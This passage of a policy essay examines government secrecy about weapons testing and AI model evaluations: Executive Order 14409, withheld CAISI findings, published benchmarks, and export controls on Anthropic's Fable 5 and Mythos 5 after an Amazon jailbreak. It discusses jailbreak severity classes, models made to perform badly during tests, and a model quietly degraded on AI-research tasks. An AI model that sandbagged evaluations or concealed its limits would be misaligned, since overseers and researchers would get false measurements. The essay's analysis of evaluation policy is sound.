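In both cases, AI makes the enemy twice as likely to find the weakness. But if other sources contain most of the same facts, withholding the document has become less useful, because an enemy using AI is nearly as likely to find the weakness without it. The Pentagon's statement is about *p*, but its decision should depend on the difference between *p* and *q*.

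The annual test reports may well belong in the last row. They and a yearly GAO assessment are the public's main source of unclassified information on major weapons programmes, so the Pentagon's worry about future reports is reasonable. This also makes the reports more valuable to Congress, the press and soldiers' families. The Pentagon has published no example of a weakness that AI found in this way. It could test the claim by asking a model to find weaknesses using public documents, once with the reports and once without, and having experts with clearances compare the results with the real weaknesses. It could then publish the difference in the number of correct answers and keep the answers secret.

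The mosaic theory has no obvious limit, because any fact could be dangerous when combined with others. It applies as easily to budgets, job advertisements, court records and university papers as to test reports. Outsiders usually cannot disprove it, since an official can always say that the dangerous combination is secret. If better AI is a reason to withhold more, officials will have to withhold more every year, including documents that previous officials had judged safe.

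Requiring officials to show what each document adds would limit the argument, but this test can fail too. If two documents contain the same dangerous fact, neither adds anything while the other is public, so officials would release both unless they examined them as a group. A stricter rule would require officials to describe the secret an enemy could infer, at least to a judge or a congressional committee with clearances, and name the documents that would let an enemy infer it. Officials would be unlikely to meet this rule for twenty-five years of reports on hundreds of unrelated weapons.

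### Publishing the cause and withholding the trigger

Based on the Patriot summary, a failure report could be divided into two parts. People outside the programme learn the most from the type of failure, its cause and its remedy. An enemy usually needs the trigger, meaning the exact conditions that make the system fail.

| Part of the report | Example from 2003 | Value to an enemy |
|---|---|---|
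| Type of failure | The computer took friendly aircraft for missiles | Low, since the deaths were public |
| Cause | Broad criteria, poor identification of friendly aircraft and crews who trusted the computer too much | Moderate, because it indicates what to study |
| Remedy | Narrower criteria, better identification and more control for operators | Low once every battery has it |
| Trigger | The speeds, heights and flight paths that produce the wrong classification | High, because an enemy could imitate them with decoys |

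An earlier Patriot failure shows that the conditions that trigger a fault can become safe to publish, but that crews need to know them long before then. In February 1991 a battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but stored one tenth as a binary number that was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours of continuous operation, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the clock was wrong by about a third of a second. The missile travelled more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

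Israeli users had noticed the problem two weeks before the attack. The Army then warned its crews about "very long" running times but did not say how long was too long. A crew that knew the limit could have restarted the computer in time. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. A year later, GAO published the cause, the trigger and the arithmetic. By then the details were of little use to an enemy, and programming teachers have used the case ever since.

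This suggests publishing the type of failure and its cause early, telling crews and allies at once what triggers it, and publishing the trigger after the repair. But repairs can take many years, and some weapons are never repaired. The Pentagon could then keep the trigger secret indefinitely, which is reasonable only if somebody independent checks that the repair is still under way.

Separating the cause of a failure from its trigger is harder for systems that learn from data. Engineers could explain the Dhahran fault without mentioning how long the Patriot battery had been running. But if a drone's image classifier mistakes a tank for a bus whenever there is snow on the turret, its developers may know only that snow causes the error. They could report that the training pictures included too few winter scenes, but an enemy could then guess that snow confuses the classifier. For some failures,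 a safe public report may contain only the type of failure and the number of systems affected.

In October 2026 GAO published a review of ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six of the projects had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor theirs continuously after deployment. Legislators can use these counts to ask who will do the monitoring, without an enemy learning how to defeat any of the ten systems.

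## Classified testing of frontier AI models in the United States

The military AI projects that GAO reviewed in October 2026 serve soldiers and their commanders. Commercial AI models reach far more people, and since June 2026 the US government has also stopped publishing its assessments of them. It first withheld findings on how well a model can break into computers, where some secrecy is easy to justify, but soon withheld other findings about the same models.

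Until then, the government's main tester of commercial models was a small civilian office in the Commerce Department that published reports on the models' capabilities. The Biden administration called it the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits a presidential order of 29 September that directs officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

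### How a developer takes part

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, models that can carry out cyberattacks, such as Anthropic's Mythos, had thrown the administration's hands-off policy on AI into disarray. But Trump did not want to slow the industry down, and he had called off an earlier signing for that reason. The order therefore sets up a review that developers may decline. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), implies these steps:

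1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian government networks, develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They consult White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body.
2. As part of this process, officials set a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
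3. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model still under development reaches the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

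The order does not specify what the benchmarks contain, and it is not entirely clear who decides what. After the passage on the threshold, the order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult several other officials but does not need their agreement. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model reaches it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) treats it as covering both.

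The 30 days in the order end when a model is released to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the time before its public release. The public may therefore have to wait longer. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply with the order's text. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned Congress that the reviews might be too short to find the risks and that a major developer might not take part.

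The order does not give anyone the power to block a model's release. However, the government used export controls against two Anthropic models that same month, so developers have good reason to cooperate with a review they could legally decline.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

Within about a week of the signing, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. At their direction, CAISI had already taken down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI continued testing models for other agencies.

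The order concerns only cyber capabilities, but the halt covered CAISI's model assessments in general. CAISI also worked on biological weapons and other threats, so the government stopped publishing findings on subjects for which it had not created a classified benchmark. The instruction also seems to have come partly from a contest between offices. Some officials told the newspaper that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, argued that CAISI should get more money and responsibility.

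The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI also did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every leading developer. CAISI chose what to publish, which made it easy for the White House to stop publication.

The halt was supposed to last only while agencies carried out the order, but five months later CAISSI had not resumed publication. On 8 November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had no permanent leader. The administration had dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two anonymous former officials said the staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that this could lead officials to soften the centre's findings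 to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

### The framework and the lawsuit

The agencies finished the framework, their plan for the voluntary reviews, by the order's deadline of 1 August, but the White House did not release it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft.

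Neither the companies nor the government has to say which models go through review or what the reviewers find. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model. The public knew this because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said so. He called the process "productive".

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. Agencies can refuse only under nine exemptions. The group sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what law allowed the government to run the reviews, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

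The first documents, 132 pages in all, came quickly. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus read them all and reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the government had blacked out nearly everything except the names of two White House technology officials. The group and the government then agreed on a narrower request for the framework, the documents naming the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for companies that join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

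On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records on its AI testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. The details come from *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on the little-known website Bot Mutiny that summarises the government's letter and its list of the records.

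| What the government withheld | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberation or legal advice |
| A draft order of 24 May, with a discussion of legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal advice |
| 28 messages that told developers which trusted partners had clearance for early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

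The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so the refusal conflicts with the reports in August that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps one part of the framework, such as an annex on thresholds, was always classified. Or officials may have classified the framework later. The 2009 order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official takes part. According to Bot Mutiny, the letter warned of "grave damage to national security", which doesn't match the wording for any of the three standard levels of classification.

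FOIA also requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government claimed it could not separate anything in the 60 pages. This is hard to believe of a document that tells companies how to volunteer, unless the other two grounds cover everything that is not classified. American courts have generally not let agencies use the exemption for internal deliberation to hide rules they apply, but the protection for communications with the president is broader. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

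The government said it withheld the 28 messages because the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that officials had received. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials approve them. The messages begin on 25 June, so officials were apparently approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

### DualChem and other published tests

Some test results still reach the public through other organisations. On 28 October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of how much AI models help people with chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes it as the first benchmark from an agreement that Scale and CAISSI signed in February 2025. CAISSI and other government experts helped decide what the test should cover and how to categorise the questions.

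According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the DualChem benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesis procedures. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly.

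A careful model would answer questions with high benefit and low risk more often than questions with low benefit and high risk. Scale's more worrying finding was that the models showed no such pattern. In most cases they answered even when they had recognised that a question might have a dangerous use.

Every developer can check its own models for this failure. The published finding is of little use to a poisoner because Scale keeps the test data private. However, a model that answers chemistry test questions correctly may still be unable to guide a beginner through making a weapon, which also requires materials, equipment and practical skill.

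Gray Swan, a private company that tests AI models, publishes even more. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on 78 models by late November, with results from tests on chemical and biological misuse and on cheating by AI agents. The company describes its methods but doesn't publish the test questions. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that Congress's auditor similarly published a test of four popular chatbots on 18 November but didn't disclose the prompts or which company's model had produced each answer.

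### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests many of the same American models and has continued to publish results on cyberattacks, the subject that the US government has classified. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts.

These figures show which model the institute tested, how long the attack was, and how often the model succeeded. A company that runs a network can conclude that it should prepare for automated attacks of this length. A criminal learns that such an attack is possible, but not which weaknesses the simulated network had or what commands the model used.

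Publishing the number of attempts also lets readers judge how reliable the result is. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 96.3 per cent chance of completing each step would finish the attack about 30 per cent of the time (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). At 99 per cent per step, it would finish about 72 per cent of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, but a modest improvement in a model can still make a long attack much more likely to work.

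Money explains part of the difference between the two countries. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI's budget was about one-eighth of the British institute's. The ratios differ largely because Transformer counted about $15 million for CAISI, including half of a two-year loan, while the Associated Press counted only the yearly $10 million from Congress. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

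A bigger budget pays for more tests, but it does not explain why the Americans stopped publishing results from the tests they ran. Close ties to intelligence agencies do not explain it either, since the British institute has them too. Transformer reports that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and that its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. British officials evidently think they can publish some cyber test results without revealing too much.

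Transformer also compared the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and those that Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. These documents list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, so the comparison is better evidence of which team received public credit than of how good each team is.

### The case for secrecy and the objections to it

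The best argument for secrecy applies to the contents of a cyber test. A benchmark might include unfixed flaws in real software, or methods of attack that only the NSA knows. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but accepts that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

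A columnist at Semafor thought the real purpose of the reviews was to give the government early knowledge of what new models could do. That knowledge could help with both cyberattacks and defence, which a government would want to keep private anyway. He also doubted that there was much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

If he is right about the purpose, the reviews combine applied military research, such as finding out what a new model could do to a Russian network, with safety testing, such as finding out whether a hospital can safely use the model. People on either side of this debate would treat the two differently. The NSA does both kinds of work, and outsiders may be unable to tell which kind a review involved, just as they could not judge the agency's changes to the DES cipher.

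Critics often compare AI models with medicines and cars, which governments test under public rules. The comparison has limits, because materials from an AI test, unlike those from a crash test, could show someone how to attack a city. But it supports publishing the rules of a test even when the test materials have to stay secret.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House to ask for the framework. Its main objection concerns the law. Tim Harper of the center told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these reviews. An explanation of the legal authority for a voluntary programme need not reveal its test questions or benchmarks. The government has nevertheless withheld the one document it identified as dealing with legal authority.

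The Federation of American Scientists objects to letting one official both set the standard and apply it, with no one outside to catch mistakes. It also points out that the order does not explain who can become a trusted partner. An organisation the government turns down therefore cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked the right connections.

It proposes a remedy for each problem. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards for testing. These centres already do secret work, have suitable staff and buildings, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government officials with clearances would still make the final decision. Separately, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

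The research centres would be independent of the AI industry but much less independent of the Pentagon, which funds many of them and includes the NSA. They could catch technical errors in the benchmark, but they would be less able to object if the NSA used the reviews mainly to find models it wanted for itself. Experts with special access can also miss problems that outsiders find, as happened with the Clipper chip.

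Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would do very little harm. A rule that hospitals and power companies may apply if they meet certain security standards reveals nothing about the benchmark or any developer's customers. The case for hiding the partners' names is stronger, because thieves who want an unreleased model might try to steal it from a small utility instead of the developer. The government could still publish how many partners it had approved and in which industries.

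### Questions, method, thresholds and results

Much of this dispute treats an evaluation as something to publish or withhold as a whole. It is easier to judge in parts. A made-up cyber test shows what the parts are:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions | A copy of a bank's network, with flaws in particular programs |
| Method | Ten attempts, 12 hours each, with common hacking tools and the model's safeguards switched off |
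| Threshold | The government covers any model that takes over the network at least twice |
| Results | One model succeeded four times |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions, partly because publishing them could reveal unrepaired software flaws or instructions for making weapons. Classification makes sense if that material belongs to the government.

The other reason applies even to harmless questions. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published test and its answers may end up in the training data. A later model can then repeat answers that it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can work out the answers to half the questions and has also memorised a fifth of all the answers, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. It will score 60 per cent instead of 50, because it has memorised a fifth of the answers it could not work out. In a test of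 dangerous abilities, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

A test of safeguards can instead make a model look safer than it is if the developer has trained the model to refuse the exact requests in the test. The model may still comply when people phrase the same requests differently.

This is why both Scale and Gray Swan keep their questions private, and neither needs classification to do so. An evaluator can keep the questions on its own computers, show them to outside researchers who promise not to copy them, and publish them when it retires the test. It can also publish a few sample questions at the start and leave them out of the score. Classification is much more restrictive because it excludes nearly all foreign researchers and most American ones, and the evaluator can't lift it.

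Secrecy about the method is harder to defend. Readers cannot interpret a result without knowing how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use and how evaluators score it, and publishing these details would usually give an attacker little help. The number of attempts, for example, can change how strong a safeguard looks. Gray Swan measured a 5.7 per cent chance of breaking the chemical safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in a single attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 69 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

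Outsiders also find mistakes in methods. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the testing of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older tests checked only whether an agent had completed a task, such as booking a flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, which evaluators will miss unless they examine every step. If the classified benchmark has a fault like this, very few people could notice it. The government may need to hide some techniques for getting the most out of a model, but it could publish the rest of the method.

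One argument for secret thresholds is that developers who knew the limit could design a model to fall just short of it, or make the model perform badly during the test. This would be a serious problem if a developer needed a licence once its model reached the threshold. The argument is much weaker under Order 14409, because a developer can avoid the review by declining to take part. The order also lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the companies with the most reason to manipulate the test may know more about it than anyone else outside the government.

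A secret threshold makes it hard to check whether officials treat companies equally. Allen argues that this matters especially because the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. Chance can also affect the outcome. If the threshold were 60 per cent on a test with 200 tasks, a model that solves 58 per cent of such tasks on average would still reach it about three times in ten. Without knowing the threshold and the number of tasks, nobody can tell whether the government covered one company's model and not another's because of a real difference between them.

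Officials could describe the threshold in words and keep the exact score secret. For example, they might say that a model meets the threshold if it can take over a well-defended company network without human help. Foreign governments would learn roughly what worries the United States, but they could probably guess that already.

The case for withholding results is strongest before a model's release, when a high score may encourage rivals to race and thieves to steal the model. Once customers can use the model, outsiders can run their own tests, so secrecy is less useful. But outsiders usually can't switch off the safeguards, so a government test without them may produce information that nobody else has. The British report on Mythos suggests that a government can publish the overall success rate even for a cyberattack, as long as it leaves out the details.

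Published results can also help criminals find a compliant chatbot, just as they help schools find a safe one. But criminals can find a weak model without them by trying several, while schools are unlikely to have anyone who knows how to test models. If the developer can fix the weakness, it makes sense to tell the developer first and publish the result on a fixed date, whether or not the repair is complete.

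American agencies can reasonably classify results about what they could do with a model against foreign networks. But every organisation that uses a model needs to know if it ignores its instructions or attacks computers outside its assigned task. Hickok notes that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Congress could require one by law, as it did for weapons tests, but the Pentagon's withdrawn test reports suggest that the law would also have to state clearly that the summary must be public.

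## Export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Review of new AI models under Order 14409 was voluntary, but ten days after President Trump signed the order, the government used export law to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Earlier disputes over secrecy mostly concerned papers, designs and program code, which readers can copy. This time the government restricted who could use models that stayed on their developer's computers.

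### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered its first model of this class too disruptive to release to more than a handful of organisations.

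On 11 June Amazon warned officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, for Fable 5. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to sources quoted in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). The formal directive arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

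| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A few vetted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated access for others |

### How using a model became an export

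The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and Business Standard published Bloomberg's report as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick required a licence before any export of the models, "including deemed export", to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

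The letter applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States because it included the term "deemed export", which extends the rule to foreigners inside the country. The term does not normally cover permanent residents, so the letter probably affected fewer employees than Anthropic's phrase "any foreign national" suggests.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. A 2018 law allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

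Mayer Brown called two parts of the letter novel. Earlier controls had covered a model's weights, not the model itself. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable a question, only text comes back and the weights stay in the data centre, so under that advice the model is not exported. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

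The lawyers accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the department factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services. But they knew of no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner on those grounds, whatever their country or purpose.

### Three explanations for the directive

The administration issued the directive without explaining it publicly. Anthropic believed that officials were reacting to Amazon's jailbreak, which Anthropic called narrow. In Amazon's tests, Fable had identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit.

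Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that finding, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the contents of Amazon's report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic had given her the report and brought her in to assess it, so she was not fully independent.

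The second explanation is that Anthropic responded badly to the warning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official complaining of the company's "recklessness". Other sources said officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June order, and that the company then dismissed their concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, received no details in the first call and never refused to fix anything. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #2* quotes an Axios report in which another source said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that nobody objected.

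Some people suspected a third motive, which was to punish Anthropic for refusing to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Anthropic had refused because it feared mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (2026) quotes an industry source who described general unease about using export controls "to gain leverage over the AI companies". Bove (2026) reported that when the controls ended, Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which could refer to security or to obedience. However, Transformer reports that the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access, which doesn't fit well with a coordinated plan to punish the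 company.

Officials had a good reason to act fast. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts, and Fable 5 differed from it only in its safeguards. If Amazon had found a general way past those safeguards, every Fable customer could have had the same abilities, and attackers could have used them while experts checked the report. Closing access for a day or two would have done little harm compared with that risk. Keeping it closed for more than two weeks is harder to justify, since experts could have tested by then whether other models found the same flaws. Transformer reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its work had little influence on the decision.

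### The conditions for return

White House adviser David Sacks said the administration hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026). Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards, because the government could approve its users one organisation at a time. Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. It exempted nobody from the rule on Fable 5, so for a few days Anthropic's foreign staff could legally use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the model with more safeguards.

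Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the promises were less voluntary than the review in the June order because Anthropic made them while the government was keeping the company's main product off the market.

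The technical fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic sets its classifiers to also block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets a request within this margin past the classifier. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous ability, and a universal one unlocks a range of them. Anthropic classed the jailbreaks reported so far as minor and said nobody had yet found a universal one for Fable 5.

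The new classifier blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more ordinary programming work. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are dangerous. Widening the classifier's safety margin might raise the number of dangerous requests it blocks from 95 to 99, and the share of harmless requests it blocks from 1 to 5 per cent. It would then block four more dangerous requests and nearly 4,000 more harmless ones.

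Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others can find the method. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure. With an agreed scale, both sides could have argued about these specific measures rather than about whether the safeguards had failed.

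### Who lost access

Security teams objected first. On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, and other experts published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counted nearly 150 signatories two days later. They argued that the directive had "taken the best models away from defenders" when defenders needed to find flaws in old and new code faster than their adversaries. They asked the government to lift the restriction and to follow four principles in future:

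- consult industry and academia;
- make AI rules through a democratic process;
- enforce them openly, and give companies time to fix problems;
- restrict no more than public safety requires.

Stamos worried that American companies would stop building models that can do defensive security research. Moussouris thought any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and the extra blocked requests partly support her view.

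Other businesses also lost access. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, told a court that it had lost the tool "at the center of its development instantaneously", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

How much security was gained in return for these losses depends on what attackers could do without Fable. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* (2026), assumed that other leading models were at most a few months behind and open-source ones less than a year. If so, even a permanent ban would have delayed attackers by only months, and defenders would also have been without the model during that time. The expert Woodward told *Scientific American* that the order would discourage people from relying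 on American companies and could let Chinese ones take over the market.

Researchers had already found that Anthropic could restrict their work without any government order. Anthropic released Fable 5 with deliberately worse help for developing advanced language models because it was worried about AI systems improving themselves. Its published documentation mentioned the limits but said they would "not be visible to the user", according to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that after protests the company apologised and made the limits visible, but kept them.

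For safety research, a hidden limit is worse than a refusal, because a team measuring how well Fable can do AI research would record a low score with no sign that it was wrong. Lambert argued in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that academics and non-profit researchers should get access without the safeguards. Anthropic could check who they are, as it does for Mythos partners.

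### Public documents about an unavailable model

Published safety research stayed public under the directive. Anthropic's documents about Fable 5 remained online, and the export rules exclude published information. Anyone could still read that the British AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards. But while the model was offline, outside researchers could not repeat those tests, run new ones or check whether Amazon was right.

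Outside researchers could test only part of Anthropic's defence. GPT-5.5 and several of the other models in Anthropic's comparison were still available, so a researcher with Amazon's report could have checked what those models found, but could not have run Fable. The public therefore depended on a few people who had seen the report, most of whom worked for Amazon, Anthropic or the government.

Fable returned with a new classifier, so it was no longer the same system that Amazon had tested. A researcher who had measured its safeguards between 9 and 12 June could no longer repeat the measurement. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But officials had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's account of the tests of its own product.

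Removing the methods from a paper causes a similar problem, as in the bird flu dispute, but a capable laboratory can sometimes work out the missing steps. Nobody outside Anthropic can rebuild Fable from a document about it. Published safety results about a model therefore give outsiders much less than a published mathematical proof does, unless some of those outsiders can also use the model. Anthropic's new reporting programme lets security researchers submit jailbreaks for Fable 5, but the company decides what to do about them, and the programme covers only cybersecurity.

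### Rules and rulings since July

*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped its lawsuit after the controls ended. The case therefore produced no final ruling on whether remote use of a model is an export. The *Progressive* and *Bernstein* cases also ended without final rulings on the questions they raised.

Anthropic won a ruling in its separate dispute with the Pentagon. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had acted illegally when it labelled the company a supply chain risk, and had wanted to make "a public example" of it for criticising the government (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The ruling makes the suspicions about the June directive more plausible, but it concerned a different decision by a different department. The government was expected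 to contest the ruling, and a narrower case was still pending in an appeals court.

In November the Commerce Department issued a lasting rule on remote access to computing power, not to AI models. It requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule also formally cancels a 2025 rule that the administration had already declined to enforce, including its control on the weights of advanced models. The new rule does not settle whether Lutnick could treat access to Fable as an export, so the department could try sending the same kind of letter to another developer.

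Anthropic has kept the division between the two models. In September it released Fable 5.1 to the public but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Most outside researchers can therefore test the safeguards on Fable 5.1 but cannot measure what the less protected Mythos 5.1 can do.

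## Sharing AI safety research between the United States and China

The June directive cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but anyone in Beijing could still read what Anthropic had published about the models' safeguards. American and Chinese researchers also write papers together, and in 2026 their governments agreed to warn each other about accidents. During the Cold War, American officials could describe the coded lock on a nuclear weapon without revealing how the weapon worked. It is less clear which parts of AI safety research are as easy to share.

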